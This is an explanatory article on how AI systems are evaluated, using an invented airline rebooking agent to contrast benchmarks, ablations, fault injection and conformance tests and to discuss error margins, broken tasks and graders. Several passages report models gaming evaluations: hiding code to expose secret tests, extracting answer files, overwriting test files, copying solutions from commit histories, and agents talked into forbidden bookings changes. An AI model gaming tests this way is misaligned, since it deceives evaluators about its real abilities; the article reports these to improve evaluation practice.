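# What benchmarks, ablations, fault injection and conformance tests can show about an AI system

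## Four ways of testing an AI system and the question each one answers

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to help decide whether to release them, buy them, or let them act without supervision. The most common method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score different systems. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 125 papers by aim and method and classified 57% of them as benchmarking. Three other methods came to AI from older fields. In an ablation, a researcher disables part of a neural network and measures how its output changes. In fault injection, an engineer introduces an error into the system's surroundings, such as a tool that returns a wrong answer, and observes how the system responds. In conformance testing, a tester checks the system's behaviour against a written specification.

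All four methods can produce a percentage, so it is easy to mistake the result of one for an answer to a question that only another could settle. They are easier to distinguish when applied to the same system.

### One agent, four tests

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to rebook passengers whose flights it has cancelled. The agent and all figures about it are invented. The agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The airline has given the model written instructions, along with tools for searching flights, looking up and changing bookings, and paying refunds. It also lets the model change a booking without asking staff. A passenger writes that she has to be in Lisbon tonight. The agent searches, proposes a flight and, once she agrees, books it.

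The airline first scores the agent on 500 tasks. Each task has a passenger's message, a practice copy of the booking database, and a description of what that database should contain at the end. The score is the share of tasks the agent gets right.

Next, a researcher tests one of the model's attention heads, which are small units that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them. She suspects that this one helps copy the booking reference from the passenger's message into the command for the booking tool. She disables the head by replacing its output with something uninformative, reruns the same messages, and compares how often the reference in the command is correct with and without the head.

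An engineer then changes the booking tool so that it reports a successful booking that never happened, but leaves the model and its instructions unchanged. The engineer wants to see whether the agent looks up the booking or tells the passenger that she has a seat.

Last, a tester takes the airline's 40 written rules for the agent, one of which forbids changing a booking without the passenger's explicit agreement. For each rule, he writes conversations that give the agent a chance to break it and records whether the agent followed it.

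| Method | What the tester changes | What the tester observes | Unit of the result | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Nothing in the system; the tester supplies 500 tasks | The state of the booking database after each task | Share of tasks solved | How often does it succeed on these tasks? |
| Ablation | The output of one attention head inside the model | The model's output with and without the head | Size of the difference | Does this part matter for this behaviour? |
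| Fault injection | The reply of the booking tool | Whether the agent notices the false confirmation, and what it does next | Share of injected faults that the agent handles correctly | What does it do when this goes wrong? |
| Conformance test | Nothing in the system; the tester writes cases for each of 40 rules | Whether the behaviour in each case agrees with the rule | A verdict for each rule | Did it break this rule in the cases tried? |

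An agent with an excellent benchmark score could accept the false confirmation every time, if the booking tool worked properly in all 500 tasks. Researchers who want several of these answers therefore have to run several tests. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) describes a study that did this. In one phase, the researchers removed parts of an agent's software to find out which parts it needed. In another, they planted a memory entry that contradicted the curated notes in the agent's workspace and checked which source the agent followed. In a third, they swapped the language model. They ran every combination of configuration and prompt ten times, since an agent can behave differently on the same prompt.

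### What is under test, and what the result is supposed to estimate

The system under test is everything the tester evaluates as a unit. For the airline, that means the model plus its prompts, tools, permissions and surrounding code, so a result for the system may not hold for the model alone. The scaffold is the part of the system that lets the model act as an agent. Here, it consists of the prompts and the code that passes the model's request to the booking tool and returns the tool's reply. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can change an evaluation's conclusions. It also estimates that, with the range of scaffolds in its data, adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10.

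The harness is the code that presents the tasks, runs the system under test and records what happened. For the airline, it is the program that loads a fresh practice database, sends the passenger's message and saves the log. The word comes from software testing, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the test harness to a horse's tack, which connects and controls the animal. Much of the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and "agent" interchangeably, and the acoustics study uses "harness" for the software that makes the agent work. *Work Agents* (2026) separates an agent harness, which handles context, tool calls and control of execution, from an evaluation harness, which sets up tasks, records runs and verifies results. Using "scaffold" for the agent's own software and "harness" for the tester's avoids most of the confusion.

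A grader, which can be a test script, a person or another model, decides whether an output counts as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to show why the choice of grader matters. The agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message can therefore score the same run differently from one that queries the database.

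A test also has a target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. This is the exact quantity the test should estimate, including the population it refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a single accuracy figure can estimate either accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions or accuracy across the wider population of questions like them. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, because the benchmark's questions are then only a sample, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. The airline probably cares more about a third quantity, the share of next month's passengers whom the agent will rebook correctly.

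Whether a result deserves belief is a question of validity, and that word covers at least three separate worries.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability or property it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. If the airline calls its score "customer-service ability" but nearly every task states the number of the flight the passenger wants, the score is decent evidence that the agent can fill in a form but poor evidence that it can help a stranded passenger whose request is vague.

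Internal validity is the degree to which a result came about in the way the researcher claims. If the practice database crashed occasionally while the researcher had the attention head disabled, but not while it was intact, some of the drop in correct references would come from the crashes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even a sound causal result does not justify generalizing to other populations, tasks, organizations or versions of the system.

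That generalization depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, users and conditions. An agent tested only on polite messages in English may do worse with angry ones in Portuguese. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI.

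### Observing a system and intervening on it

In a benchmark or a conformance test, the tester picks the inputs but doesn't otherwise interfere with the agent. In an ablation or a fault injection, the tester changes something inside the model or around it and compares the outcome with that of an unaltered run.

An intervention can give evidence about causes that observation alone can't. Say the researcher had only watched the attention head and noticed that it is highly active whenever a booking reference appears. The head might be doing the copying. It might also respond to any string of capitals and digits, for some purpose that has nothing to do with the booking tool. Both stories fit the observations. They make different predictions about what happens when she switches the head off. (The experiment is less clean than this makes it sound: *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*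 (2024) cautions that single neurons and small clusters often encode several concepts at once, so a local injury can disturb more than one function.)

However, the result applies only to the altered situation. Passengers will never use the model with one attention head removed, so its error rate in that condition doesn't predict how often they will encounter errors. Similarly, the engineer learns how the agent responds to a false confirmation, but not how often the real booking system issues one.

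The line between the two isn't always sharp. An evaluator who runs two models through the same 500 tasks, with everything else held constant, is in effect intervening on the choice of model, and benchmarks are mainly for such comparisons. Ablation still differs from the other three methods because it is used to study a system's inner workings. Burden and colleagues leave such research out of their survey because they take evaluation to measure behaviour directly. Developers also use "ablation" more loosely, to mean removing a component to show that their new design benefits from it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) contrasts that use with ablation as a way to learn how a network is organised inside, which is the purpose of the experiment on the attention head.

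### Estimating a rate and searching for a violation

The airline needs tasks that are representative of some population, including routine ones, to estimate how often the agent succeeds. A tester who wants to know whether the agent can be talked into changing a booking without consent does better to write the conversations most likely to make it fail, even if they are unrepresentative. For example, a passenger might say "sounds fine, I suppose" and then ask about baggage, or a husband might agree on his wife's behalf.

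Testers search for violations deliberately because a random sample can easily miss rare ones. If the agent breaks a rule once in every thousand ordinary conversations, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of containing no violations. The airline could therefore see a clean record and, with enough passengers, still have violations every day. A tester who looks for the awkward cases may find a violation in an afternoon.

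But the findings of a search can't be turned back into a failure rate. If a third of the tester's trick conversations end in a violation, that third reflects his skill in writing them as much as it reflects the agent, so it doesn't estimate how often passengers will meet a violation. One violation is enough to show that the agent does not always keep the rule, but however many cases pass, the next one may fail. Burden and colleagues similarly point out that failing to find flaws in safety testing does not show that a system is safe. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defines a pass verdict as meaning that the observed result gives evidence of conformance to the requirement being tested, so a pass does not certify the product as a whole.

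In fault injection, an engineer may draw faults at random from a list to estimate how often the agent recovers, or search for a fault that makes it charge a passenger twice. The engineer has to report which of these they did, because the same number of failures means different things in the two cases.

### Where the methods come from

Benchmarks in their present form go back to the shared tasks of the 1980s, but researchers judge them by ideas from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) after a committee of American psychologists had spent four years on what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it, and had found the subject poorly worked out. Ablation descends from lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats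 the two as the same kind of intervention, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) traces the practice through work on fruit flies, vertebrates and humans. Fault injection comes from dependability engineering, which deals with computers that have to keep working when some of their parts fail. Engineers in that field deliberately cause faults to see whether the safeguards hold.

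Conformance testing developed in telecommunications, where equipment from rival manufacturers must follow the same protocol to communicate. The general framework is Recommendation X.290 of the ITU (1995), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It was first published in 1988 and is still in force. The work is laborious. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *iPanda*, count more than 200 requirements in the specification of CoAP, one internet protocol, and say a typical compliance check involves hundreds of scripted tests. They describe a conformance test as verifying whether code does what an outside document requires, whereas ordinary software testing verifies what the code does.

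### Two inferences beyond the result

The airline commissioned the four tests to learn how the agent will do with real passengers and whether, all things considered, it should go live. To answer either question from results on 500 practice tasks, the airline has to make an inference that none of the tests supplies.

To predict performance in real use from a test result, the airline would have to know its usage profile, which is the mix of requests and conditions the agent meets and how often each occurs. On a quiet day, most requests might be changes of date. In a storm, the agent faces thousands of cancellations, full flights and a booking system that responds slowly or wrongly. Burden and colleagues distinguish tasks taken from actual operation, tasks sampled from a distribution representative of real use, and tasks that somebody designed. If the airline's staff designed the 500 tasks,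 the weight of storms and quiet days in the score depends on how many tasks the staff happened to write for each.

The other inference draws one verdict from several results. The crudest version is pooling, which combines results into one number as though they estimated the same quantity. The airline could average its benchmark score, the share of false confirmations that the agent caught and the share of rules with no recorded violation, and call the average "reliability". The three percentages have different denominators (tasks, injected faults and rules), and their average is not the success rate for any population.

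Careful arguments in words can fail in much the same way. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two inferences can each be well supported while the chain that joins them is not. He gives the example of legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because of how they had built it. In a later evaluation, it hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. He argues that the chain holds only if the studies match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence supports the link between them. The airline's benchmark and its fault-injection test cover the same agent but differ in conditions and outcome, and no one has yet measured how often the booking system's confirmations are false.

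## Benchmarks: how a score is produced and what can make it wrong

In the invented example, the airline's rebooking agent solved 420 of 500 benchmark tasks, a score of 84%. The airline had made a series of choices before the agent received its first message, and changing almost any of them could have changed the score.

### From a task to a percentage

An item is one task plus whatever the grader needs to mark it. In the airline example, that is a description of the correct final state. The harness presents the item with a prompt that explains the job. The scaffold then keeps the model running until it stops or reaches a limit on time, money, steps or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The grader marks the outcome, and the harness averages the marks.

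FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how detailed these steps can be. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, and it must submit its answer as a short Python function. At 660,000 tokens the harness forces the model to submit in its next message, and at 1,000,000 the run ends. The submitted function has 30 seconds to finish. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, so a model that needed a slightly higher limit scores the same as one that made no progress.

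The tester also decides how many attempts each task gets and how to combine the results. Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds (pass@k). Others require all k to succeed (pass^k), which is closer to what a company needs from a customer-service agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) estimates pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs as C(c,k)/C(n,k), the fraction of k-run subsets of the n runs that contain only successes, and then averages over tasks.

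Two agents with the same average score can have very different pass^5 scores. If the airline's agent had an independent 84% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all five attempts for only 42% of tasks (0.84^5). If it always solved the same 420 tasks and always failed the other 80, its pass^5 would be 84%.

### How far chance can move a score

For n independent tasks and a pass rate p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For the agent this is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the airline can report 84%, plus or minus about 3.2 points. Halving that margin would take 2,000 tasks.

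The formula treats the 500 tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks, so the interval accounts only for sampling error. A mistake in the answer key can change the score substantially without widening the interval.

It also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the airline's staff had thought of 100 situations and written each in five wordings. If the agent always did equally well on all five, the airline would have only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin would be 7.2 points. In general, if tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m−1)ρ. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin is about 5.6 points. Standard errors that allow for such groups are called clustered, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reports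 that they can be more than three times as large as standard errors that ignore the groups.

Repeated runs of one task form a group too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 90 customer-service tasks 24 times each and found that two ways of grading the 2,160 runs agreed on 56.2% of them. Treating the runs as independent would give a margin of about 2.1 points either way. Im instead resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 49.6% to 62.7%, roughly three times as wide.

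Repeating each task makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task i. With K runs of each of n tasks, the variance of the score is [Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1−pᵢ))/K]/n. The second term reflects the agent's inconsistency on a given task, and more runs shrink it. The first reflects which tasks the airline happened to write, and only more tasks reduce its contribution. If the airline ran every task five times and counted 2,500 independent results, it would claim a margin of 1.4 points, which is right only if every task is equally hard.

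Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the airline's standard error were too small by that much, its true margin would be between 5.3 and 8 points.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks calls for a different calculation, one that pairs their results on each task. Say a rival agent solves 435 of the same 500 tasks, or 87%. If the airline compares the averages as though each agent had faced its own set of tasks, the difference is 3 points with a margin of 4.4, so it could easily be chance. But both agents solved or both failed most of the tasks. Suppose the rival alone solved 25 and the airline's agent alone solved 10. Only those 35 tasks help show which agent is better, and the margin falls to 1.96 ×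 √(35 − 15²/500) / 500, or about 2.3 points, which is less than the rival's 3-point lead, so the lead now looks real.

Comparing item by item helps because the two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their results had been unrelated, they would have had different results on about 124 tasks, and the item-by-item comparison would not have helped the airline. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish these pairwise differences, with their standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of scores. An outsider can't calculate the standard errors or the correlation from the two averages alone.

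### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The system under test gets a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 500 in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for a change to a diagram tool imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%,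 the tests checked for functionality beyond the description, for instance when the original repair had fixed three faults and the description covered only one.

Those percentages amount to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no legitimate repair could pass them, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so OpenAI had reason to question what further gains on the benchmark would show.

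The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly errors that lower scores. Errors that raise scores occur in problems that a model passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems without a correct repair.

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that models had met the problems or their solutions in training. It first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that its description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning recalled the release notes that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem, while another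 model checked that the questions hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fixes or exact wording for some problems, which is good evidence of exposure but doesn't show how many points of any model's score came from memory.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems, but later retracted the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little to catch an incomplete repair.

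Pass rates on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But 80.3% of the 731 tasks is about 587, and even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, because the tests checked too little, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

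Problems written specifically for a benchmark can also contain many errors, even though they don't reuse code and tests that programmers wrote for each other, as both benchmarks above do. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath for the benchmark, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. At one stage Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it assumed 10% to be cautious when it estimated that a fifth of the set was probably out of reach for the models of the day. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

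Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed similar. So the old scores were a fair guide to which model was better at these problems, but they understated how many each model could solve.

### Graders that pass the wrong runs

Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the system solved the task. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

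In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes the run if the database is unchanged at the end. A program that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the test file with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, instead produced a score that was too low. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28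 percentage points.

A cheap precaution follows for the airline: run a do-nothing agent through the 500 tasks and print its score beside the 84%.

Many companies have no description of the correct final state, at least for live conversations, so they ask a language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent did well. Im tested whether this "LLM judge" can replace a check of the database, using 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Two agent models attempted each task three times under four arrangements of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im graded every run with the benchmark's own comparison of final states, with a judge, and with the same judge plus the company's policy document. Im also graded each run with a simple rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

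When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own grading on 56.2% of runs. Of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark graded as failures, the judge passed 929. These agents score about 53% overall under the benchmark's grading and about 96% under the judge's.

To find out which grader was closer to the truth, two people labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11 of these runs the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The conversations tended to end pleasantly, and the original judge passed all 11. Im then gave several judges the complete transcripts, since the original had sometimes read shortened ones:

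| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own grading | 82% | 0 | 9 |

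A stronger judge did better, but when given the policy it marked most of the good runs as failures, along with the bad ones. There were only eleven forbidden changes, and the two labellers were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. In the first round, their labels for policy compliance matched on only 65% of runs.

The benchmark's own grading disagreed with the human labels on about 18% of runs, after weighting to represent the full set. It wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 11%, so most of the error cancels and the average is about 4 points too low. The original judge wrongly passed 40% and wrongly failed 2%, so almost none of its error cancels. The direction of a grader's mistakes therefore matters as much as their number for an average score, but every mistake matters when the grades are used to find which runs went wrong.

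### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The difference comes from what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize calls both of them harnesses, but in the terms of the airline example, memory belongs to the scaffold, and so to the system under test. The two headline figures also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7%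 in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. Retaining its reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

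OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize thinks that using the same minimal interface for every developer's model makes the comparison fairer. OpenAI and ARC Prize want to measure different target quantities, and each harness suits one of them. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

Scores can mislead when they are compared without harness labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently featured the 99.9% score, and many readers then saw it next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed this comparison itself. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

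Resource budgets have similar effects. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests of cyberattack skills in which performance kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so the score depended on the token budget the tester set. They also describe cases where time limits interrupted so many runs that a small gain in an agent's efficiency produced a large gain in its score.

### What to do with a run that cheats

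METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks: the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually summarizes a model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

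METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheats as failures estimates how often the model solves a task within the rules. It assumes the model should have done so and didn't, though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting cheats as successes estimates how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. Discarding them removes data unevenly, because the model cheated on particular tasks, and METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers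 none of the three numbers robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

(OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review was for confidential material and that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

The airline could face the same decision on a smaller scale. If the agent had copied the expected database state from a stray file in 30 of its 420 successes, its score would be 78% with those runs counted as failures, 84% with them counted as successes and 83% with them excluded. The airline would have to look at how the agent got its results to know that it had a decision to make.

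### Reading the logs

A run log records the instructions, each step the agent took, the replies from its tools, and the grader's decision. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluations of agents aren't credible unless someone analyses these logs, because many different events can produce the same pass or fail. A run may fail because the agent refused, a tool was missing or the scorer had a bug. One such bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a METR task suite by 16%.

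They tried this on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with 13 models. First they looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used these to work out what a faulty task looks like. Two language models then read the logs, without seeing the benchmark's result, and judged whether each run should have passed. The researchers checked the resulting tasks by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty: nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

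Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, and the figures imply that agents' pass^5 on the removed half was under 2%. The case for the higher score therefore rests on the manual check of each task, not on the fact that the score doubled. A do-nothing program scores 38% on this same benchmark. A benchmark can pass agents that do nothing and also fail agents that do the task correctly, and the average doesn't show how the two errors balance.

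Logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often.

One objection to having language models read the logs is that this brings back the problems of LLM judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and they want people to validate a sample of the labels. Im's results suggest that this validation is important. They also show how incomplete logs can mislead a model reviewer. One of Im's safeguards was a model that reviewed each proposed database change using a digest of the conversation, with every message cut to 800 characters. In one run it rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which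 appeared at character 950 in the full record and so had been cut from the digest.

After the run, the airline still needs to read the 80 failures and a good sample of the 420 passes, correct or remove faulty tasks, and decide how to treat any shortcuts before seeing how each choice affects the score. If the score is still 84%, that is the agent's success rate with its current model, prompts and tools on these 500 tasks, given one attempt at each, a stated budget, and grading by database comparison. The margin of 3.2 points extends the result to further tasks of the same kind, provided the tasks are independent. The airline would need a new run if it changed the model or gave the agent a longer memory. Whether the tasks represent the ability to help stranded passengers depends on how the staff chose them, and a larger or cleaner run of the same tasks would not settle that.

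## Benchmarks: from a score to a claim about an ability

Suppose the airline in the invented example has repaired its faulty tasks and checked its grader, and its agent still solves 420 of the 500. The 84% is then an accurate measure of the share of tasks solved. The airline's managers would like to make a broader claim, such as that the agent is good at customer service, but the score alone can't justify it. Developers make the same kind of inference when they present a mathematics score as evidence of reasoning, or a score for declining dangerous requests as evidence of safety.

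### From reasoning to word problems and back

The argument behind a benchmark goes from a phenomenon to a task to a metric, and Bean and colleagues add a last step, the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the score. For GSM8K, the claim is that a model that solves grade-school word problems can reason. The argument can fail at any of these steps.

A benchmark may test several abilities at once. GSM8K's creators say its problems are difficult because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in either. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill each problem requires.

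A task may require an ability that its makers didn't mean to test. For example, a model can set up a word problem correctly and then get the multiplication wrong. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator for this reason, but a tester who leaves out the calculator may record a lower score for the same reasoning. Bean and colleagues would rather have the model submit an arithmetic expression and let the scoring code evaluate it.

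A benchmark's items may also misrepresent the task. Some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success on those questions therefore doesn't predict how it will do on the same kind of problem with larger numbers, which language models have tended to handle badly.

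Exact-match scoring gives full marks to a model that remembers the answer or reaches it by a bad argument. Models have scored significantly lower on newly written problems that resemble GSM8K's, which suggests that memory helped them on the originals. A study of the errors would show whether models fail because they reason badly or for some other reason, but the GSM8K paper doesn't include one.

Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they have reservations about claims that sometimes extend from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". More modest claims depend on fewer conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes one of the most modest, that a model would do about equally well on new items from the same population. Even that claim requires conditions such as keeping the test items out of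 the model's training data.

### How often benchmark makers defend the chain

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, starting from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522 by reading titles and abstracts. Then 29 experts read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a check on 50 papers, the automated screen wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review.

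One expert coded each paper with a questionnaire about its phenomenon, task, metric and claims. For a random sample of 46 papers, a second expert did the same independently. The two gave the same answer 68% of the time on average, but they agreed much less on several questions behind the main findings:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| The makers define the phenomenon | 78.2% | 54% |
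| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those given | 49% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | 32% |
| The makers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |
| The makers compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% |
| The makers compare models with people | 32.4% | 80% |

Two experts who each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66% of papers. The real experts' agreement on whether a paper defines its phenomenon was lower. The sample is small, but the first four rows are best read as rough impressions. They suggest that experts often can't tell from a paper what its benchmark is supposed to measure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the score.

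Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, many papers therefore don't include the analysis a reader would need to tell whether the reported differences are noise.

The review's figure of 31.2% for papers that compared their results with a more realistic setting also looks better than it is. The counts in its appendix show that only 23 papers, about 5%, made such a comparison, and that the experts had coded 119 benchmarks as already realistic.

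The review covers papers published up to 2024, so it does not cover the many agent benchmarks that have appeared since. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists have developed several ways to check construct validity.

Content validity is how well a benchmark's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. If many of the airline's real cases involve families who have to travel together and none of the 500 tasks do, even an accurate score omits part of customer service. The airline can check for such gaps by reading its tasks.

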